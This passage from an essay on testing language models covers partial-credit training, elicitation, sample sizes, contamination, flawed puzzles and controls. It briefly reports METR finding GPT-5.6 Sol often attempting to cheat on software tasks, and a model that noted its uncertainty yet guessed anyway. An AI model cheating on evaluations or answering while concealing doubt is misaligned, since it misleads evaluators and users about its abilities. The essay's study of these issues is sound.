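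The logarithm makes rare successes count for more. Suppose *c* = 0.4 and a model succeeds 1% of the time and otherwise abstains. If its success rate rises to 2%, its average reward rises by only 0.006, but the new objective rises by 0.6 × log 2, or about 0.42. Training therefore keeps pushing the model to attempt problems even when it almost always abstains.

They trained one model, based on Qwen3 4B, at five values of *c*, with a different instruction in the prompt for each. For *c* = 0 they instructed the model always to attempt an answer, and for *c* = 0.8 to be careful and avoid guessing. On AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the careful setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

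Those figures imply that the model abstained from at least 73% of the problems in the careful setting, though all of them have answers. That would frustrate a user who wants an attempt at every problem, but most of the lost answers were wrong. If the model attempted every problem in the other setting, the careful setting raised the share of its answers that were right from about 21% to about 67%.

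Abstaining from a hard problem is different from recognising one that has no answer, so the team also tested the model on AbstentionBench. Its F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 with *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 with *c* = 0.8, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 0.590. The caution learned on answerable mathematics seems to have carried over to unanswerable questions. But each setting had a different instruction as well as a different reward, so the instruction's wording may account for some of the improvement.

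This is the best experimental support so far for the scoring argument, because changing the reward changed how often the model guessed. It also changed the model's written reasoning. A version trained only on right and wrong answers wrote that it was unsure and then guessed anyway, with lines such as "I'll guess 1". The version trained with partial credit wrote that it wasn't confident and replied "I don't know". At least some of the time, the first version had registered its uncertainty and guessed because only an answer could earn credit. No one has yet shown how far this holds for large commercial models, whose training is mostly secret.

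### Unit and fraction errors

None of these experiments reports separate results for units or fractions. UMWP includes some problems with impossible amounts, but Kamiński and colleagues don't score them separately. Kalai and colleagues suggest that "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may mislead models because it is rare in training text, but they don't test it.

The closest evidence comes from an older test by Ma and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 often missed misused units while solving a problem but usually recognised them when asked directly. Those errors are better explained by a failure to apply knowledge the model had than by a lack of knowledge.

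Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m is a different case because the question contains all the information needed to answer it. Experiments on this comparison suggest that models compare the numbers and units only roughly. A probe for missing information would not detect this problem, and a penalty for wrong answers would help only if the model's confidence fell when two lengths were nearly equal.

For mixed currencies, a tester with an open model could try to separate the explanations. The tester could fit a probe on problems with a missing number, then use it to score "How many dollars are 5 dollars and 4 euros?" with and without an exchange rate. If the scores differed and the model still replied "9" when the rate was missing, it probably detected the omission and answered anyway. If the scores were the same, the model might not have detected the omission, or the probe might not work on currencies,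 so the tester would need to fit another probe on currency questions. To test the role of reward, the tester could retrain the model, rewarding it for asking for the rate, and then try it on currencies not used in the training.

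## What a wrong or right answer shows about a model's limits

Suppose a tester asks a model how many dollars 5 dollars and 4 euros make, and it replies "9". This shows that the model can get the question wrong with that prompt and those settings. One wrong reply is not enough to conclude that the model can't handle mixed currencies, or that language models don't understand money, though people often do. One correct reply would not be enough to reject either conclusion.

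### Failure and success are not equally informative

Gwern Branwen, a writer who experimented heavily with GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, argued that sampling from a model "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". He compared this to an IQ test, which a child can easily fail on purpose but is very unlikely to ace by accident. A prompt that reliably gets a model to solve a kind of problem shows that the model has the ability in some form, but when a prompt fails, a different one might still work.

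Testers use the term "elicitation" for the choice of prompt, settings and tools. Branwen's rule of thumb was to check for four faults before attributing a wrong answer to the model's limits. The prompt might be unclear, the model might be unable to process enough text at once, the tokens might obscure the digits or letters that matter, or random sampling might have picked an unlikely word.

Scott Alexander's June 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet* gives a good example of an unclear prompt. Marcus had tested GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, with the opening "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", expecting "English". GPT-2 continued with "Spanish", and so did a 2022 version of GPT-3. Alexander pointed out that people from New Jersey rarely announce that they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a reasonable guess. When he instead asked GPT-3 for the most likely first language of someone who grew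 up in Trenton, it answered English.

Rewording can also make a model seem more capable than it is. Another of Marcus's prompts described someone who left their keys in a pub and went home, and GPT-3 answered that the keys were in the person's purse. Alexander reworded the prompt twice. GPT-3 answered first that the keys were "gone", then that they were on the table in the bar. If a model has a one-in-three chance of guessing right, three attempts will produce at least one right answer about 70% of the time. A tester who finds a wording that works should try it on new questions before crediting the model with the ability.

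A model also can't conclusively fail Branwen's standard, because he wrote that what matters is "whether any prompt works", and nobody can try every prompt. The claim that a model lacks an ability gets stronger as skilled testers try more approaches without success, but it remains provisional.

### The case for testing the default behaviour

Most people type a question and read the reply without searching for the best prompt, so a failure that a better prompt would have prevented still misleads them. A model's ability to catch a problem is especially limited if the prompt has to point out the problem first, because a user who knows to write "check whether the exchange rate is missing" has already noticed that it's missing.

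A developer can work around this by adding a general instruction to every conversation, which makes the elicited behaviour the default. But the instruction can also cause false alarms. Davis found that GPT-3, when told it could reply "yo be real", also gave that reply to meaningful questions.

It helps to report both the success rate with an ordinary prompt and the best rate among the tested prompts. In the study by Gu and colleagues, Qwen3 30B abstained on 21% of incomplete questions by default and on 66% when instructed to check for gaps. The 21% is a better guide to what an ordinary user would get. The increase to 66% shows that much of the shortfall was not a lack of ability, although the model still missed a third of the gaps.

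The purpose of the test determines which number matters more. A company deciding whether to let a model answer customers' billing questions needs the default rate. Someone assessing whether criminals could use a model for fraud needs the best rate, because criminals can try many prompts and keep the one that works.

### How many replies a tester needs

When a program samples its replies, each one is a single draw from many possible replies. If a model fails on a fraction *f* of draws, the chance of *n* correct replies in a row is

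(1 − *f*)ⁿ

The chance that a model with failure rate *f* gives 30 correct replies out of 30 falls to 5% when *f* is about 9.5%. A tester who sees that result can rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 10%. For longer runs with no failures, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of replies.

| Correct replies in a row | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
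|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

By the same standard, a screenshot of one wrong reply is compatible with a model that gets the question right 95% of the time. Screenshots are also a biased sample. If a thousand people ask a question that a model gets wrong 1% of the time, about ten will see a wrong answer, and those are the answers that get shared. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* complained that critics like to share bad samples even more than other people like to share good ones.

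Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model gives a wrong first word a probability of 40% and two correct first words 30% each. At temperature zero, the program always picks the wrong word, so every repeat fails. With ordinary sampling, 60% of replies would start correctly. The same LessWrong participant said that some of the GPT-3 errors then in circulation had arisen this way. Repeats at temperature zero add almost no information, so a tester learns more by changing the wording.

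Accuracy measured over 30 attempts is still very uncertain. The programmer Simon Willison discusses a test of addition in which GPT-4o's accuracy in consecutive cells of one row was 63%, 50%, 63%, 53%, 60%, 60% and 30%. If each cell had 30 attempts, as in his own rerun with another model, the first six figures could all reflect the same underlying rate of about 58%. The last figure would be 9 right out of 30, which is probably a real drop.

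Thirty replies to one question are also evidence only about that question. To learn how a model handles mixed currencies in general, a tester needs many different questions about them. Asking 20 questions ten times each gives less evidence about that general ability than asking 200 different questions once.

### Retesting GPT-3

A dispute in 2022 over whether GPT-3 had improved shows how the choice of questions affects the result. For an article in MIT Technology Review in August 2020, Marcus and Davis had written about 80 short scenarios for GPT-3 to continue, and ran nearly all of them at two settings. After Alexander cited some of the failures as problems that newer models had solved, they ran the set again. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, give both tallies:

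| Grade | 157 tests in 2020 | 80 tests in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 71 (45%) | 40 (50%) |
| Flawed | 16 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| Failure | 70 (45%) | 32 (40%) |

Branwen says that Marcus and Davis first looked for failures using AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a modified GPT-3. When a colleague tried the scenarios the game had failed on GPT-3 itself, GPT-3 solved about half. The 45% success rate therefore applies to questions that a related system had already got wrong, and it probably understates how well GPT-3 would have done on similar, unfiltered questions.

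Davis and Marcus concluded that GPT-3 had improved only slightly on a strict scale, though its errors had become subtler and less bizarre. The five-point gain is too small to establish even a slight improvement. If the replies are treated as independent, the tallies are consistent with anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 18. The gain would also disappear if the graders had decided four borderline cases differently. The graders passed a reply that said a teaspoon of lubricant had made cranberry juice "extremely sweet and syrupy", but failed one that sensibly suggested asking a waiter for a spoon, because it added that you might ask for a fork to eat the soup.

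Some of the errors were on questions with a hidden fault. One scenario described a photograph of several artists, including Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, and Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928. GPT-3 answered that the photograph was taken no earlier than 1928. No such photograph can be genuine, and Davis and Marcus graded the reply a failure.

Alexander reran only six scenarios, all of which GPT-3 had failed in 2020, and scored the new version at 4.5 out of 6. Davis and Marcus objected that retesting only old failures can detect improvement but not deterioration. Suppose a model never changes and has a 50% chance of getting each of 80 scenarios right. It will fail about 40 on the first run. If testers rerun only those 40, it will get about 20 right and seem to have improved greatly. Rerunning the 40 it first got right would reveal about 20 new failures.

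Davis and Marcus's example of deterioration was a scenario in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly gave seven in 2020 but gave five in 2022. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they ran each scenario only once in 2022, at a temperature of 0.7, and a second run might have produced seven. Chance may also explain why Alexander got a correct continuation of a scenario about grape juice while theirs was flawed. Davis and Marcus warn that results would vary if anyone repeated the tests.

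The objection rules out using six old failures to measure how much GPT-3 had improved overall. It matters much less for Alexander's main claim, that none of these failures had revealed something larger models of the same type could never do. Old failures are the right cases to retest when someone claims that such a model can never do something, and one reliable success refutes the claim. Alexander also said that Marcus might still be right about a deeper limit, but that the examples didn't demonstrate it.

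### Why published questions lose value

The economist Gary Smith noticed an improvement in GPT-3 at about the same time and suspected a trick. In January 2022, he had asked it four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. The answers were yes, because spiral stairs curve outwards, then that it depended on whether he had a TV, then no, then yes. He asked twice more on 18 March, and both answers were advice not to do it. Some vague replies to other questions also became definite overnight. The reply on whether a quarterback should lie down before throwing a football changed from "no easy answer" on 18 March to no on 19 March.

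Smith knew that OpenAI had employed about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, and he inferred that they were correcting the answers to questions he had published. OpenAI denied that it hired anyone to edit generated answers, and Smith later said he had been mistaken. The change since January probably came from a newer model. The overnight changes could have been chance, since he compared single replies. When someone else asked the model several times whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, which was one of Smith's questions, most replies chose the match, but one said either would do.

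His worry was reasonable even though his explanation was wrong. Once a question appears online with its correct answer, both can end up in the text used to train the next model. Developers may also train on questions of the same kind. Testers call this contamination. A correct reply may then come from memory of the published answer.

To check whether a model has memorised an answer, testers can write new variants of the question that require the same skill. For "Which is larger, 9.11 or 9.9?", they might use 7.13 and 7.8. If a model gets the famous pair right 30 times out of 30 but averages 60% across many new pairs, it has probably memorised the famous one. If the scores are about the same, memorising that pair doesn't explain them. Alexander did a simple version of this check by trying a similar example alongside each of Marcus's prompts, and reported that OpenAI hadn't just added the published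 answers.

Variants of a question need to be as hard as the original. If a tester replaces 9.11 and 9.9 with 7.138264 and 7.8, the numbers are new, but one is also longer, so either change could explain a lower score.

### River crossings with no solution

A wrong answer can also result from the tester's mistake. The best-known recent case is *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper that Apple researchers published in June 2025. They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, gradually making each one larger. Accuracy eventually fell to zero on all four, and many commentators took this as proof that the models didn't really reason.

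In one of the puzzles, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a boat, which can't cross empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people when there were two or three pairs, and three people when there were more.

A boat for three can't get six or more pairs across. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be on the same bank as their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. Six agents can't cross in one trip, so at some point they must be split between the banks. The first trip that splits them carries at most three agents, which puts at most three pairs on the far bank.

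Someone then has to bring the boat back. If all the agents on the far bank return, the group is back where it started. Otherwise one complete pair must return, because two pairs don't fit in the boat, and this leaves at most two pairs across. Another pair can cross, but then a pair has to return again. Every time the boat is back at the starting bank, at least four agents are still waiting there. The group can get further only if all the waiting agents cross together, but the boat holds only three.

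Five pairs can cross, because two pairs on the far side leave just three agents waiting. With a boat for four, any number of pairs can cross, since two pairs go over and one comes back.

Alex Lawsen pointed out the impossible cases in his reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credited the model Claude Opus as a co-author. He later said he had written it partly as a joke, and it had mistakes of its own, but anyone can check the argument about the boat. The Apple team had scored models as failing puzzles that have no solution, so a model that correctly replied "this can't be done" would have received no credit.

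Lawsen also objected to the use of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With *n* disks it takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 disks. Even at two tokens a move, the full list would exceed a limit of 64,000 tokens. When Lawsen asked models for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, they wrote one successfully.

Some of the original findings still hold. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had already collapsed at around 8 to 10 disks, where the list of moves still fits within the token limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the puzzle with three actor-agent pairs and a two-person boat, which can be solved in 11 trips. On the hardest puzzles, the models wrote less reasoning even though they had plenty of tokens left.

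A later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), found that models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about 8 disks but could solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles were solvable. The earlier scores for six or more pairs in a boat for three are no evidence of a limit, because those puzzles have no solution. The results support a narrower claim, that reasoning models from early 2025 often made mistakes when they had to write out a long solution move by move without tools.

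Faults like this are common even in carefully prepared tests. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, written and vetted by experts. Its second version, released in June 2026, corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If all the models in a test fail the same question, the tester should check the question before drawing conclusions about the models.

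### The age of the captain

People also answer questions that have no answer. In a French study published in 1980, researchers at a mathematics education institute in Grenoble gave 97 children aged about 7 to 9 this problem: "A ship is carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain?" Seventy-six of the children (78%) combined the numbers to get an age, such as 36.

Older children do it too. In 2013, the American teacher Robert Kaplinsky asked 32 pupils aged about 13 or 14 how old a shepherd is if he has 125 sheep and 5 dogs. Three-quarters gave a number. In Germany, Hendrik Radatz reported in 1983 that children became more likely to answer such questions during their first years at school. About one in ten of the youngest tried to calculate an answer, compared with more than half of those in the third and fourth years.

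A common explanation for the children's answers is that they had learned what the educationalist Guy Brousseau called the didactic contract, the unspoken rules between teacher and pupil. One such rule is that a school problem has an answer and that the numbers in it are there to be used. The answers don't suggest that the children believed goats make a captain older. Schooling seems to have strengthened the habit of using the numbers to produce an answer, and training that rewards answers may do the same in models.

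These studies show that a confident answer to a nonsense question isn't enough to prove that a language model understands nothing, although people often argue that it is. The same reasoning would imply that most of the children in Grenoble didn't know what a captain or a goat was. Hofstadter's conclusion from GPT-3's answers about the Golden Gate Bridge therefore needs further evidence.

The comparison with children doesn't show that models understand. Children show outside arithmetic lessons that they know what ages and animals are. For a model, a tester has to collect that evidence with matched questions, such as "Does the number of goats on a ship affect the captain's age?" If a model answers no to this and then 36 to the original question, it has the relevant fact but didn't apply it. If it answers yes, it gets the fact itself wrong. Most of the children who left out the remainder in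 the bus problem could divide, so their answers also raise the question of whether they lacked knowledge or didn't apply it.

The question about the ship captain's age is too famous to be a good test, because any large model's training data will include discussions of it. A tester could use a new version, such as "A baker sells 14 loaves and 9 rolls. How many years has she been married?"

Even the original question about the captain's age has more than one good reply. When a Chinese school district used it in an exam in 2018, someone online estimated the animals' weight, looked up the licence needed for a ship with that much cargo, and worked out that the captain must be at least 28. A grader who accepts only "it can't be answered" would mark that reply wrong.

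### When a right answer misleads

Branwen's asymmetry assumes that a right answer comes from the ability being tested. A model that guesses which of two numbers is larger will be right about half the time, and a model that objects to every question will get full marks on a set of nonsense questions. A model with web access may find the published answer.

Models can also pass a test in a way the tester didn't intend. The research organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate how long a task the model can complete. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated attempts to cheat, which the model made more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. If a tester counts successful cheating as success, the score no longer measures only the ability the tasks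 were meant to test.

Models have fewer ways to cheat on short edge-case questions than on software tasks, but the tester should still read a sample of the right answers. A reply that says 1.2 m is longer than 110 cm "because 1.2 m has the larger unit" is correct by luck, since the same reasoning would also make 1.2 m longer than 130 cm.

### GPT-5.6 Sol on mathematics and nonsense

People tend to assume that a system that can do hard things can also do easy ones. GPT-5.6 Sol is a clear counterexample. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that collects test results, listed these two scores on 11 July:

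| Test | Score | Likely count | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullshit Benchmark | 27.3% | 15 of 55 | 59th of 158 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, second version | 82.93% | 34 of 41 | 2nd of 38 |

The mathematics score fits the published size of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 43 problems in Tier 4, two of them public. That leaves 41 private problems, and 34 correct answers out of 41 is 82.93%. The public can't see the private problems, but OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, which is a reason for some caution.

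The 27.3% nonsense score is harder to trace. Arena says an earlier version of BullshitBench had 55 general questions, and 15 out of 55 is 27.3%. The current version has 100 questions, so counting questions would give a whole percentage. But each question gets three grades, and 82 clear-pushback grades out of 300 would also round to 27.3%. The older version is the more likely source of the newsletter's score, but this can't be confirmed without a published count. The score also can't be compared with GPT-5.4's 48% on the current version to show that OpenAI's models got worse.

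Chance can't explain the difference between the two scores. If the counts are right, the 95% ranges are about 17% to 40% for the nonsense questions and 69% to 92% for the mathematics. But percentages on different tests aren't on a common scale, so ranks are a better comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol beat almost every model listed on mathematics, but 58 of the results listed for the nonsense questions were better than its own.

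The tests reward nearly opposite behaviour. Every FrontierMath problem is supposed to have an answer, and the model can run Python programs before it submits one. It can score only by persisting with problems that look strange, but it loses points for persisting on BullshitBench. Arena suggests that training models to reason teaches them to solve whatever they're given, which could produce high scores on FrontierMath and low scores on BullshitBench. This model's results fit that explanation, but two scores for one model aren't enough to establish it.

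BullshitBench also grades pushback, so a low score doesn't show that a model can't spot nonsense. Ashita Orbis argues that the benchmark rewards one style of reply, citing a correlation of 0.965 between a model's score and how often its grades match those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The correlation is weak support for this argument because Claude earned the grade for clear pushback on 91% of the questions, so any model whose grades usually match Claude's must also have a high score.

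Anthropic's scores rose steeply between Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is better evidence against a fixed limit. Arena infers from the gap between developers that the behaviour is trainable. GPT-5.6 Sol's result therefore reflects how OpenAI trained and set up one model, and doesn't show a limit on language models in general.

### Controls that turn a failure into evidence

Someone who wants to claim that a model has a limit needs to rule out the other explanations for its failures. Seven controls cover most of them:

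| Control | What the tester does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Variants | Asks many new questions of the same kind | One odd or memorised question |
| Repeats | Samples each question several times | An unlucky draw |
| Matched questions | Adds answerable versions that differ in one respect | Weak arithmetic, or objecting to everything |
| Several prompts | Tries a plain prompt, a request for reasoning and a warning | Poor elicitation |
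| Tools on and off | Allows and forbids search or a calculator | Missing information or lack of room to calculate |
| Human baseline | Gives people the same questions and instructions | A faulty or unfair question |
| Dated version | Records the exact model, settings and date | A later change in the model |

For the question about dollars and euros, a tester might write 20 variants with different amounts and currencies, each with a matched version that states the exchange rate. Running every version ten times with each of three prompts, with search on and off, would produce 20 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 2,400 replies. A program can collect them quickly, and a person can check a sample of the grades.

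The pattern across conditions matters more than the total score. If the model adds the bare numbers only with the plain prompt, it has the ability but doesn't use it by default. If it also fails when the question includes the rate, it may be unable to do the conversion. The strongest evidence of a limit would be that a model solves the matched versions but adds the bare numbers in all 20 variants, with every prompt, with or without search. Even so, 20 failures out of 20 are consistent with a success rate of up to about 14% on similar questions.

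The human baseline has to use the same conditions as the model's test, because people who are told that some questions are faulty will find more faults than people who aren't. Even careful adults also give some absurd answers. In surveys, about 4% of respondents have agreed that lizard people rule the earth. A model that fails 4% of a set of trick questions may be no worse than the people it is compared with.

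The version matters because the same product name can refer to different models over time. Lacker's 2020 tests and Davis and Marcus's 2022 tests used different systems called "GPT-3". When Willison reran the addition test, he named the exact file, a compressed copy of Qwen3.8 27B, and stated that reasoning was off. Anyone who has that file can repeat the experiment years later. With a commercial model, a tester can record the version and date, but the company may withdraw the model before anyone checks the result.
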